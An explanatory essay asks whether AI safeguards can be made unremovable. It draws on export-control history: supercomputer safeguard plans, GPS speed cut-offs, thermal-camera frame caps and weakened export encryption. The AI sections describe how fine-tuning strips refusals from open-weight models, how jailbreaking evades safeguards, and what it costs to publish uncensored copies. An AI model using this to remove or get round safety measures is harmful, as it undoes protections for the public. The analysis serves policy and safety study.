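# Can safeguards be built into AI products so that customers cannot remove them?

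## What a built-in limit is and what it would take to call it unremovable

A built-in limit is a technical restriction that a maker puts into a product to stop customers from using some of its capabilities. Some satellite navigation receivers, for example, stop reporting their position above a set speed, which makes them of little use for guiding a ballistic missile. Some AI models that anyone may download refuse requests for help with a weapon. In both cases, the customer possesses the product that contains the restriction. A safeguard is a built-in limit meant to stop harmful use of an AI product. Whether developers can make one that customers cannot remove is unsettled, but governments have decades of experience with the same problem in other goods.

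### Export control in brief

Most of that experience comes from export control. Many sensitive products are dual-use goods, which have both civilian uses and military or otherwise dangerous ones. Governments don't want to ban all trade in them, so they publish control lists of goods that need an export licence, usually defined by technical thresholds. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a group of states that has coordinated restraint in missile exports since 1987, keeps one such list as an annex. The March 2024 version covers airborne satellite receivers that can provide navigation information at more than 600 metres per second, over twice the speed of a passenger jet.

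A threshold like this gives the maker a reason to build in a limit. The entry does not cover a receiver that stops giving output above 600 metres per second and has none of the other listed features, such as special anti-jamming antennas. In other cases, a government grants the licence on condition that the exporter fits the limit. Receivers belong to the milder of the regime's two categories. According to the MTCR's 2017 handbook, most goods in that category have uses unrelated to weapons of mass destruction. Governments have more latitude with these goods, and an earlier edition of *The MTCR Annex Handbook* describes case-by-case review.

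The broader lists of dual-use goods go back to CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which the United States and its allies set up in 1949 to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom was not based on a treaty, made decisions by unanimous consent, and had a staff of 14 in the 1980s. Its 17 members agreed in November 1993 to close it, and it ended on 31 March 1994. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, they kept using the CoCom lists domestically until a successor was ready.

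The Wassenaar Arrangement is that successor. In December 1995, 28 states agreed on its founding terms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls*, each government now decides for itself what to export and none can veto another's decision. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* counts 42 participating states, including Russia. The members keep amending the thresholds, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* include changes from December 2025. Each country brings the changes into force through national law, on its own date. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) marks entries that come from an international regime with a letter code, M for the MTCR and W for Wassenaar.

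A licence approves a sale, but problems often arise afterwards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes this point about American controls on AI chips, which rely on someone being able to check how a buyer uses the chips and notice when they pass through a third country, but provide no way to do either. A limit built into the product would do some of this without an inspector, as long as customers could not remove it.

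### Weights, fine-tuning and who holds the model

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on data. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further. Developers use it to teach a model to decline harmful requests, but anyone else who has the weights can also fine-tune the model towards whatever behaviour they choose.

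An open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, is one whose weights anyone may download, run and change. A hosted model stays on the seller's servers, and customers send it requests over a network and receive its answers. Both kinds can carry safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, found that users can remove safeguards much more easily from open-weight models, and that nobody can recall weights after release. As a middle ground, some sellers let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights.

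### Where a limit can sit

A limit can be built into hardware or into software that the customer holds. It can also depend on a permission that the seller must keep granting, or consist of a capability that the maker left out. The kind of limit determines what a customer would have to do to get around it.

A safeguard is weakest in software the customer possesses, because the customer can overwrite it. Developers often surround an AI model with separate filter programs that screen requests and answers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. A trained refusal is harder to locate because it lies in the model's weights, with no separate program to switch off, but the customer can still overwrite the weights, since they are data on the customer's disk.

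To remove a limit built into hardware, a customer has to modify each device separately. Researchers have proposed an AI version, "hardware locking", which would tie a model to certified, secure machines so that copies would not run elsewhere. Casper and colleagues expect it to help in niche applications at best, because it requires highly specialised equipment.

If a product needs the seller's continuing permission to work, the seller keeps some control after the sale. Hosted models are the extreme case, since every answer passes through the seller's computers. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, the company restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

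If the maker leaves a capability out of a product, customers cannot unlock it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that no later user can reactivate a capability the model never learned (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI). A user may still be able to supply what is missing by training the model on it or by pasting in a document with the question.

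### Removal, evasion, substitution and diversion

People say that "the controls failed" about several different events, and the difference decides what a seller or a government could have done.

*Removal* means disabling the limit in the product itself, for example by fine-tuning a model until it stops refusing. *Evasion* means getting the forbidden result while the limit stays in place, for example by jailbreaking a model, which is wording a request so that the safeguard does not catch it. The seller of a hosted model can respond to an evasion by changing the model for everyone, but a publisher of open weights can only release a new version and hope that people adopt it.

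In *substitution*, the customer leaves the restricted product alone and gets the same capability from another product without the limit. States did this with satellite navigation when, to avoid depending on the American GPS, Europe funded Galileo, Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars. Improving the speed cut-off in receivers could not have prevented this.

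*Diversion* means moving a product to a user or place that its licence does not allow. During the Cold War, Soviet intelligence officers routed an American VAX 11/782 computer through South Africa, West Germany and Sweden before US authorities intervened. The only restriction was on who could own the machine, so the officers had no technical safeguard to remove. Diversion hardly applies to an open-weight model, because the developer has already offered it to everyone.

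### The cost test

A customer removes a limit when unrestricted use is worth more to them than the removal costs, plus the penalty they can expect. Write *V* for the extra value of unrestricted use, *C* for the cost of removal (money, skilled time, the risk of ruining the product), *p* for the chance of getting caught and *F* for the penalty. The customer goes ahead when

*V* > *C* + *p* × *F*.

This model is crude. It leaves out scruples and the people who remove limits for fun. It also treats removal as the only way around a limit, but customers will evade the limit or switch to a substitute if that takes less effort or money. Few removals are therefore poor evidence that a limit works. Still, the inequality is enough to show why the same limit can be strong in one product and nearly worthless in another.

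In a hypothetical market, 1,000 people buy a restricted product, and unrestricted use is worth $500 to each. Removing the limit takes $2,000 of expert work. A buyer with an unrestricted product runs a 1% risk of a $10,000 fine, which is an expected penalty of $100.

| | Each device needs its own alteration | One altered copy of the software works on all |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of removal for all 1,000 | 2,000,000 dollars | 2,000 dollars |
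| Cost per buyer | 2,000 dollars | 2 dollars |
| Cost per buyer with expected penalty | 2,100 dollars | 102 dollars |
| Worth it for 500 dollars? | No | Yes |

If every device needs separate work, nobody removes the limit. If the limit is in software and copies are free, six buyers can pool their money to pay the expert, come out ahead, and give the altered software to the other 994 for nothing. The expert's fee then adds almost nothing to the cost per buyer, so to deter copying the government would have to raise the expected penalty to nearly 500 dollars. At the same fine, that means catching about one in twenty copiers instead of one in a hundred. The maker could instead make copies useless to other buyers, for instance by giving each unit its own key so that an altered copy runs on only one device.

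Open-weight models are about as close to the right-hand column as a product can get. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open-weight model from Meta, for under 200 dollars of computing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites this result. Spread over 1,000 users, the computing cost is less than 20 cents each, not counting the researchers' time. Tse and colleagues likewise conclude that users with few resources never have to do the difficult part, because a more skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model.

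This happens in practice. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 3,471 original models with their refusals deliberately removed and 8,164 repackaged copies compressed for ordinary computers, or about 2.4 for each original. Only 24% of the people who alter models also repackage them, and taking down an original does not remove the copies. Producers published about 89 such originals a month before late 2025, when a public tool automated most of the work, and about 338 a month afterwards. Some of that growth probably reflects the larger supply of open models to alter, but a fall in *C* should produce this kind of increase.

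### Why "how often" is hard to answer

It is usually impossible to judge a limit by the share of customers who defeat it, because neither the number of removals nor the number of units in use is known. People who unlock a controlled product have good reason to keep quiet, so the known cases over-represent those who were caught or wanted publicity. Manufacturers seldom publish how many restricted units they sold. If a lock has no known defeats, it may be a good lock, or hardly anyone may have wanted what it guards.

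The removal of safeguards from AI models is less well documented than the available figures suggest. 10a Labs searched largely by keyword, among repositories that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026, and counted originals separately from copies. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000 language models on the same site, over an earlier and partly overlapping period. That is more than three times the 10a Labs count, but the methods differ too much for the two figures to establish a trend or contradict each other. Neither count includes models that someone altered and kept on a private disk. The 2025 paper also reports an average of 15,461 downloads per model, but one person may download a file several times, or download it and never run it. These figures give a minimum for the amount of removal but are of little use in estimating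 its rate.

### Absolute claims and claims about cost

The June 1996 annex of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an official precedent for saying that a component "cannot" be removed. It treats a system that contains one of the most sensitive items as equally sensitive, except when the item "cannot be separated, removed or duplicated". The clause sets no budget, skill level or number of hours for the attempt. If it is taken literally, a single counterexample disproves such a claim, even if a state laboratory spent years producing it.

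Researchers who work on AI safeguards mostly try to make them difficult to remove, rather than impossible. *Self-Destructing Models: Increasing the Costs of Harmful Dual Uses of Foundation Models* (2022) is an early proposal for models that resist harmful adaptation. It compares that idea with export controls on AI hardware, which can hinder someone who wants to train a large model from scratch but do much less against someone who already has the weights and wants to adapt them. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can at best make the work "sufficiently onerous". Defence is difficult partly because the defender acts once, before release, and the attacker decides afterwards how long to keep training, as Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Few Steps Further*.

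A claim about how hard a limit is to remove is useful only if it specifies for whom. Tse and colleagues distinguish four levels of attacker, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. Where one altered copy can circulate, the claim should be based on whoever can remove the limit most easily and is willing to share the result, though a seller will be tempted to cite the difficulty for the typical customer. The claim also has to cover how well the product works afterwards, since a model that answers every request but has lost its competence is of little use to an attacker.

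A built-in limit only needs to be strong enough that removing it costs as much as building or buying an equivalent product without it. At that point, a rational customer would switch to the equivalent product, so strengthening the limit further achieves nothing. "Unremovable" can usefully mean that a limit meets this threshold, though the threshold falls whenever somebody releases a comparable model with no safeguards. Research on tamper resistance, the ability of a safeguard to survive deliberate changes to the model, has a similar aim. Tse and colleagues describe the goal as making removal comparable in effort to full retraining. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, but Casper and colleagues estimate that even a fine-tuning attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

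## Supercomputers, satellite receivers and thermal cameras sold with limits, from the 1980s

In 1985 there were 109 American-made supercomputers in the world outside the US Defense Department, and Japan was the only other country that made them. The State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of once-secret papers, explains that officials wanted to watch these machines closely because they could help to design nuclear weapons, hunt submarines and develop directed-energy weapons. The United States and Japan had therefore agreed that, as a condition of every foreign sale, the buyer had to keep out citizens of the countries that CoCom restricted.

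Officials expected monitoring to work mainly by deterrence. They thought a foreign scientist was unlikely to run military work on a Western supercomputer if there was reason to believe somebody would check it. In the cost test, monitoring raises *p*, the chance of getting caught, but does little to change *C*, the cost of removal, because the machine has no lock to remove.

### The Cray in New Delhi

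India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. A fast enough machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while slower ones needed more than 150, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. By December 1986, the two governments had been deadlocked over safeguards for a year. India regarded American operators and surprise inspections as an infringement of its sovereignty, and the United States had reportedly stopped insisting on either.

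India signed the deal in October 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* put the price at $20 million. India had asked for the two-processor Cray X-MP/24 but got the one-processor X-MP/14. A minister told the Indian parliament that the processors were identical and the technology exactly the same (Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987)). The first restriction on India's machine was just that it had one processor fewer, and a restriction like that lasts only until someone adds a processor.

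The remaining controls on supercomputers relied on supervision. The negotiators kept their draft terms secret, but the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, later published a standard plan in *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*. The buyer signs the plan, promising to use the computer only for approved work and not to move or upgrade it without permission. The computer must run software that admits only authorised users, limits their usage and logs what they do. Security staff monitor the system round the clock, control the passwords, inspect programs as necessary and delete any that fall outside the licence. They keep the logs for at least two years. American officials can inspect the site on short notice, read the logs and analyse any program that has run on the computer.

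Nearly all of these safeguards depend on the buyer's own staff. The computer would run a weapons simulation as well as a weather model, and an administrator with full control of it could presumably hide a job from the log. The obvious remedy is to post someone from the seller's side. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the Delhi machine stayed under direct American security until 1994. That is hard to reconcile with the reported concession on American operators, unless the Americans guarded the computer without running it.

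Zaphiris Christidis told The Next Platform that he did this kind of monitoring for IBM on weather computers in China. Every three months he sorted the logs by user and application and wrote a report, which IBM passed to the US government. He never saw anything remotely suspicious. But the logs mostly showed only each program's name and how long it had run, and he pointed out that nobody would name a file after a nuclear explosion. His reports are therefore good evidence against careless misuse but weaker evidence against misuse that someone took care to hide. However, China had its own supercomputers, so an American one would have been an odd choice for secret work.

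There is one report of the Delhi safeguards stopping somebody. In 1992, *The Times of India* described aeronautical engineers who wanted to use the weather service's Cray for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. They were refused, and Cray cited the episode as proof that its safeguards worked. This account comes from a 1993 article by Stuart Auerbach, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021). But the engineers had asked openly, so their case doesn't show whether the safeguards would have stopped a missile calculation submitted as a weather program.

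Auerbach wrote mainly about a second sale, which collapsed. The Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore had ordered a $10 million Cray supercomputer, and the company built it. American agencies then argued for two years about how to ensure that nobody used it for nuclear weapons or missiles. India gave up in December 1992, and the computer became a test bed for spare parts in a Wisconsin factory.

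By then India had spent about the same sum on developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked as many as 256 small, readily available computers. The Param cost $350,000, and its latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had ordered. It came with no safeguards. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against nuclear proliferation, thought the Param vindicated the policy, since India had been forced to build for itself what America shouldn't sell it. Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce called the affair a horror story for both American business and non-proliferation.

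India's parallel computers seem to have been imperfect substitutes for a Cray. Martin and Raghuram quote a former Param engineer, who had moved to Cray's parent company, as saying that a weather program transferred to the Param gave inexact results and unstable performance. The head of the Param's developer replied that the program had been written for a Cray, and that the Param had met the benchmarks anyway. Both men had a commercial interest in what they said. The plans of India's main nuclear research centre are better evidence. It had built its own parallel computer, but in 1996 it was planning to buy a Cray because its own machines would need modification for some high-speed jobs. The refusals probably delayed and inconvenienced India's weapons scientists somewhat, but they also created a competitor that American officials could not supervise.

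### Computers that reached weapons laboratories

In 1996 the United States relaxed its computer export rules for about 50 countries, including Russia, China and India. Sales to military customers in these countries needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), but sales to civilian customers needed one only above 7,000 (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*). Between those two figures, the rule worked only if the seller knew, and admitted, who the customer was.

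IBM's Moscow subsidiary sold 17 computers that year to Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. It told IBM headquarters that they were for oil-field research, according to court papers reported by Miller (1998), but an IBM employee installed at least 16 of them at the laboratory. The subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid a criminal fine of $8.5 million and a civil penalty of $171,000, the most the charges allowed (Bureau of Industry and Security's *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports* (1998)). Russia declined to return the machines. As a compromise, 16 of them went to a civilian computing centre (Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*).

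Silicon Graphics, another American manufacturer, sold four systems to a second Russian weapons laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the company had agreed to a $1 million criminal fine and a $182,000 civil penalty, which also covered some unrelated violations.

A third company, Sun Microsystems, lost track of a server in China. A Hong Kong firm bought it without needing a licence and resold it to a scientific institute near Beijing, but it turned up at a military research institute in Changsha, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Is China Diverting High Technology to US Foes?* It went back to the United States in November 1997. Sun and two subsidiaries later paid $291,000 to settle charges over this server and two more for the Egyptian army, along with various other charges (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sun Microsystems, Inc. Settles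 Charges over Unlicensed Exports* (2003)). The official in charge of export controls said the Changsha discovery showed that the safeguards worked. The Washington Examiner's commentary *Guess Who's Misusing a Computer?* countered that his department had looked for the server only because congressional committees asked.

These cases, which involve 24 computers, are all diversion. The sellers had no licence for the sales, so there was no safeguard plan, no log for an inspector and nothing for the customer to defeat. Two other incidents come closer to a broken limit. Eight of the charges against Sun were for breaching the conditions of licences it did hold. And in 1997, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Made in America*, IBM upgraded a licensed machine in India twice without asking for a new licence, taking it from 1.4 billion to 5.8 billion operations per second. In both incidents the seller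 ignored the terms, which a plan signed by the buyer does little to prevent.

Nobody knows how many computers were diverted, because the government was slow to check. Of the 390 fast computers exported in fiscal year 1998 that required a follow-up visit, officials had checked 104, or 27%, when Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reviewed the programme. All 104 were where they should have been. Two others, whose checks were unfinished, may have gone to a military user (GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*). Nearly two-thirds of the 286 unverified computers were in China, which had allowed no such visits until 1998, according to GAO's *Export Controls*. By January 2002 the backlog was about 700, including some computers no longer fast enough to be worth controlling.

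Even a completed visit mainly confirmed where the computer was. It is unknown how often, if ever, anyone ran forbidden programs on a machine under a safeguard plan.

### When ordinary computers caught up

The other problem was that no computer counted as a "supercomputer" for long. McLoughlin and Fergusson trace how far the government had to raise the licensing threshold. The figures below from 1996 onward are for civilian customers in countries such as China and Russia. The separate military threshold ended in 2000.

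| Year of change | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

That is almost a thousandfold increase in ten years. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the level at which the government required a licence in 1992. *China Exploits U.S. Computer Advances* (Laris, 1999) describes an American supercomputer sitting under a blue tarpaulin at a geology institute in Beijing. It had cost more than $300,000. Its replacement cost $20,000, fitted on a desk and was 562 times faster.

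Raising the threshold spared the licensing office from processing office equipment, but it also ended the supervision of machines that had needed it the year before. In one case, officials had voted against selling a Cray to Israel because it would go to a classified site that Americans could not enter. Then the threshold rose to 7,000 MTOPS, so the model no longer counted as a supercomputer, and the requirement for a security plan lapsed without anyone circumventing it. The sale could go ahead, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*.

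Customers could also link several uncontrolled computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts when the threshold was 28,000, and called the control system ineffective. One of its examples was in India. Officials at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster is harder to run than to build. Without a vendor's software to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data, staff had to do this work by hand. A weapons programme can usually supply the extra labour.

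In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a measure that counted arithmetic operations and adjusted for the type of machine. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula treated a group of cheap microprocessors as equivalent to a purpose-built supercomputer. The limit under the new measure has also had to be raised. The American regulations still require safeguard plans for the fastest computers, according to a copy that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026.

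Nobody seems to have tried a physical limit. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994) sketched one in *High-Performance Computing* for the transputer, a British microprocessor that engineers could easily join into large systems. A manufacturer could make circuit boards on which the links between chips stopped short of the edge connector. The chips on one board could then work together, but a customer could not join many boards into a supercomputer. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) recommended that the Commerce Department look into physically modifying exported computers to block upgrades. The department studied other options but not this one, and planned no further work. Performance thresholds returned in 2022 for AI chips, which again raised the question of what a maker can do to the hardware.

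### Satellite receivers that go silent

A satellite receiver is a much cheaper product, and its limit is simple. The receiver works out its position and speed from radio signals, and its software compares its speed and altitude with fixed limits. For many years these were 1,000 knots (514 metres per second) and about 18,000 metres. Hobbyists still call them the "CoCom limits".

Makers of GPS receivers applied the height and speed limits differently. The old American rule covered receivers designed to give results both above 60,000 feet (about 18,300 metres) and at 1,000 knots or more, so a maker could comply by shutting off the receiver only when it passed both limits. Some makers shut it off at either limit, which also complied but was stricter than necessary. The radio amateur Phil Karn called the inconsistency arbitrary in an exchange with Perens (*GPS limits*, 2020). A balloon can drift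 up to 30,000 metres at a few metres per second, and a receiver of the stricter kind stops working on the way, even though the balloon is moving far too slowly to be a missile.

Some school physics shows what the cut-off does to an actual missile. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a projectile launched at 45 degrees with speed *v* travels a distance

*R* = *v*² / *g*,

where *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared. For a range of 300 km, the speed when the engine stops has to be

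*v* = √(*g* × *R*) = √(9.81 × 300,000) ≈ 1,700 metres per second.

This is more than three times the old speed limit. Even at the top of its arc, where it is slowest, the missile travels at about 1,200 metres per second. A compliant receiver therefore stops reporting its position during the launch and does not resume until the air slows the missile near the end of its flight.

The limit is useful because it shuts off the receiver before the missile's engine stops, which is when an accurate speed reading would matter most. After that the missile coasts, so any error in its speed when the engine stops changes where it lands. By the same formula, an error of 1 metre per second moves the impact point by 2*v*/*g*, or about 350 metres. If the engine accelerates the missile evenly along its 45-degree path for 60 seconds, a receiver with the "either" rule stops working after about 18 seconds, when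 the speed passes 514 metres per second. One with the "both" rule stops working after about 42 seconds, when the altitude passes 18,000 metres.

By the same formula, a rocket that stays within the limit of 514 metres per second can still fly about 27 km. The cut-off also doesn't affect most cruise missiles and drones, because they stay below the speed of sound for the whole flight.

According to Perens, the United States rescinded the old limits in 2014, though not every manufacturer has removed them. *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment* (Kim, 2022) describes the current missile-related control, which uses the MTCR's threshold of 600 metres per second for airborne receivers, with no altitude condition. Receivers designed for missiles or large unmanned aircraft are controlled whatever their top speed. An ordinary commercial receiver with no decryption or special antenna typically falls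 into a less strict category.

Some customers legitimately need a receiver without the limit. A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7,500 metres per second, so a limited receiver would be useless to it. Makers supply unlocked versions to satellite builders and other buyers they trust, under any required licence. Spaceborne receivers have their own category in the American rules, and Kim notes that they are eligible for an exception that lets exporters ship to 37 allies without a licence.

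Other people have avoided the cut-off by building receivers without one. In a software receiver, a cheap radio records the raw signal, and an ordinary computer program works out the position. The format of the civilian signal is public, and the people who wrote open-source programs had no reason to include a speed limit. Two amateur rocket builders flew such a system several times. They could reconstruct the flight afterwards from the recorded signal, but had trouble getting positions live, which a missile would need. Commercial receivers had also failed on their flights that stayed below the limits, so the cut-off can't have been their only problem, and perhaps wasn't the main one.

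Building a software receiver is a form of substitution, and it leaves little reason to remove the cut-off from a commercial receiver. A government that can build a 300 km missile can probably also program a receiver, or guide the missile with gyroscopes and accelerometers, which need no satellites. The cut-off mostly burdens builders who depend on off-the-shelf parts. There is no reliable count of how many receivers have a cut-off or how many owners have disabled one.

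### An error in the signal itself

The United States also put a limit in the GPS satellites themselves, where customers could not remove it. Until May 2000 it deliberately degraded the civilian signal, a policy called Selective Availability. Civilian positions could be off by as much as 100 metres, while military receivers with the right keys could correct the error.

Civilian users could correct for Selective Availability, which worked largely by making the satellites' clocks slightly wrong. A GPS receiver finds its position by measuring its distance to several satellites, and a clock error makes that distance wrong. If one satellite appeared 40 metres too far away, the error would be about the same for every civilian receiver in the region, including one fixed to a lighthouse whose exact position was known. Equipment at the lighthouse could compare the measured distance with the true one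 and broadcast the difference, and receivers on nearby ships could subtract it. This technique, differential GPS, also removes some natural errors, so a corrected position could be more accurate than one from an undegraded signal alone.

This evasion was legal. By the late 1990s, the US Coast Guard was broadcasting corrections for an error that another part of the US government was adding to the satellite signals.

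The advantage of Selective Availability over a lock in the receiver was that the government could change it for everyone at once. During the 1990–91 Gulf crisis, American troops were short of military receivers and used civilian ones, so the government turned the error off. In May 2000 it turned the error off permanently, and every civilian receiver in the world became more accurate overnight without its owner doing anything. But the government could not degrade the signal for a missile builder without also degrading it for a fishing boat nearby.

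### Thermal cameras at nine frames a second

Thermal cameras form a picture from heat, so they work in darkness and through some smoke. Firefighters, building inspectors and soldiers use them. The Wassenaar list controls many of the common uncooled models but exempts those with a maximum frame rate of 9 hertz (nine pictures a second).

The limit on frame rate is meant to make the camera less useful against moving targets. A vehicle at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) travels 2.2 metres between frames at 9 hertz, and 0.33 metres at 60. At the lower rate, a person aiming at the vehicle or a machine steering towards it is always working from a badly outdated picture. A building inspector loses almost nothing, because the wall being inspected does not move. This is an advantage in a built-in limit, because *V* in the cost test is close to zero for most honest customers and few of them have any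 reason to look for a way round it.

Manufacturers have designed their product lines around the exemption. Axis, which makes security cameras, lists two US export classifications for several of its thermal series in its *EU export fact sheet*. The version that runs at 30 frames per second has a controlled classification, and the version that runs at 8.33 has a milder one.

The best evidence on how hard it is to speed up a slow camera comes from a US Commerce Department rule in the Federal Register (2009), which began to require a licence for software that could raise certain cameras above 9 hertz. The department explained that such software could bring cameras already exported up to the level of those that need a licence. So in at least some models, the cap was a setting and the sensor could run faster. That puts these cameras in the worse column of the cost table, because software can be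 copied. In its explanation, the department gave no example of anyone using such software and no estimate of how many cameras it could speed up.

The same rule loosened the controls on faster cameras. Exporters could now ship models of up to 60 hertz, with no more than 111,000 sensor elements, to 36 countries without a licence, as long as the camera was not going to a military user or into another product. They had to report the buyers and serial numbers twice a year. The department's stated reasons were the growing number of foreign suppliers and the more relaxed licensing of other governments. The *2012 Night Vision Assessment*, a US government survey, found that sales of uncooled cameras then jumped between 2009 and 2010. It links the timing to the new rule, but non-American sales jumped as well, so some of the growth must have had other causes.

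The government also did not rely on the frame cap for the buyers that worried it most. The 2009 rule added the category that includes the slow cameras to the list of goods needing a licence for certain military uses in China. Military buyers elsewhere faced restrictions too. The armed forces of a group of close allies needed a licence for 9-hertz cameras until 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the requirement. These restrictions suggest that an army could still find a slow camera useful, or could speed it up.

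The bigger weakness is that customers can buy faster cameras elsewhere. When the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed tighter infrared controls in the 2010s, many companies objected that the draft ignored what was on sale from countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, as the bureau acknowledged in its final rule. China is not a member, and its manufacturers now sell hobbyists and hunters thermal cameras that run at 25 and 50 frames per second. A customer who can order one of those has little reason to tamper with a model capped at 9 frames per second. Smuggling cases are also poor evidence of how well the cap holds, since anyone who can smuggle a fast camera doesn't need to unlock a slow one. The number of capped cameras sold is unknown, as is the number that owners have sped up.

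The list's second exemption, which requires much more of the maker, covers thermal cameras built into passenger cars to help the driver see at night. To qualify, the camera must work only in the vehicle it was intended for or in an authorised maintenance facility, and it must contain an "active mechanism" that stops it working when somebody removes it. The list leaves the design to the manufacturer. One obvious design is a camera that switches on only after it receives a coded reply from the car's electronics.

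This provision is about as close as export law comes to requiring a safeguard that customers cannot remove, but it sets no standard for the safeguard's strength. The wording seems to cover both a lock that a student could bypass in an afternoon and one that would defeat a well-equipped laboratory. The same list's test for mass-market encryption at least takes the degree of difficulty into account, since it requires that the user cannot "easily" change the encryption.

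## Encryption weakened for export in the 1990s, and the harm found in 2015

The word "easily" was added to that test later and made it less strict. When the United States settled a general rule in 1992 for exporting mass-market software with encryption, it required that users not be able to alter the encryption at all. This condition was meant to keep the encryption key short.

### Key length

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number, the key, and anyone who has the key can unscramble it. Computers store the key as binary digits, or bits. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and an eavesdropper without the key can try them one after another. For 40 bits there are

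2⁴⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776

keys, about 1.1 trillion. Computers that test a million keys a second get through all of them in under 13 days, and on average they find the right one in half that time. Each added bit doubles the work.

| Key length | Time to try every key at a million a second |
|---|---|
| 40 bits | 12.7 days |
| 56 bits | about 2,300 years |
| 64 bits | about 585,000 years |
| 128 bits | about 10²⁵ years |

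The sender and receiver also have to agree on a key over a line that others can tap. Web browsers of the 1990s mostly did this with RSA, a system in which one key is public. RSA keys have to be much longer because the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and an attacker who can split the product into its primes can work out the private key without guessing. A 512-bit product has about 155 decimal digits.

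### The American rule

Until 1983, every export of encryption needed its own licence from the State Department, under the same law as munitions. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists the conditions under which mass-market software later became exempt from those rules. The software could use 40-bit keys with either of two named algorithms, and could exchange those keys using RSA keys of up to 512 bits. It had to prevent the user and other programs from changing the encryption or the key lengths. Products meant only for banking could use keys of any length.

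To check a product, the State Department sent the company test data and a key. The company encrypted the data and sent back the result, and the product qualified if the result was correct. This test showed that the program used the approved algorithm correctly, but not whether a customer could change the program. However, the government usually kept source code, which programmers write and can easily modify, under the stricter rules.

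A short encryption key lets the American government, and anyone else with enough computers, read a foreign customer's messages. A speed cut-off in a satellite receiver affects only the owner, by making the receiver less useful.

### Browsers in two strengths

Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered 128-bit encryption in the United States but only 40-bit encryption abroad. In July 1995 Hal Finney, an American programmer, published a recording of a session encrypted with the 40-bit version and challenged people to decrypt it. Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, decrypted it in eight days. He announced on the Bugtraq mailing list that he had used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, and had searched a little over half the possible keys, which works out to roughly 800,000 keys a second. David Byers and Eric Young, working with Adam Back, had found the same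 key two hours earlier.

A Netscape spokeswoman replied that reading one message had taken 120 computers eight days, and that the next would take just as long, according to a news report on the Cypherpunks mailing list (1995). She was right, but the cost of the computing was falling fast. Netscape put it at 10,000 dollars or more. By January 1996 a student using a specialised computer had cut it to 584 dollars, according to a press release on the same mailing list. A year later Ian Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers.

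Doligez thought the export version was meant to be weak enough for governments to break but strong enough to resist amateurs, and that it failed to resist amateurs. A fixed key length can't let governments in and keep amateurs out for long, because amateurs eventually get the computing power that only governments had when officials chose the length.

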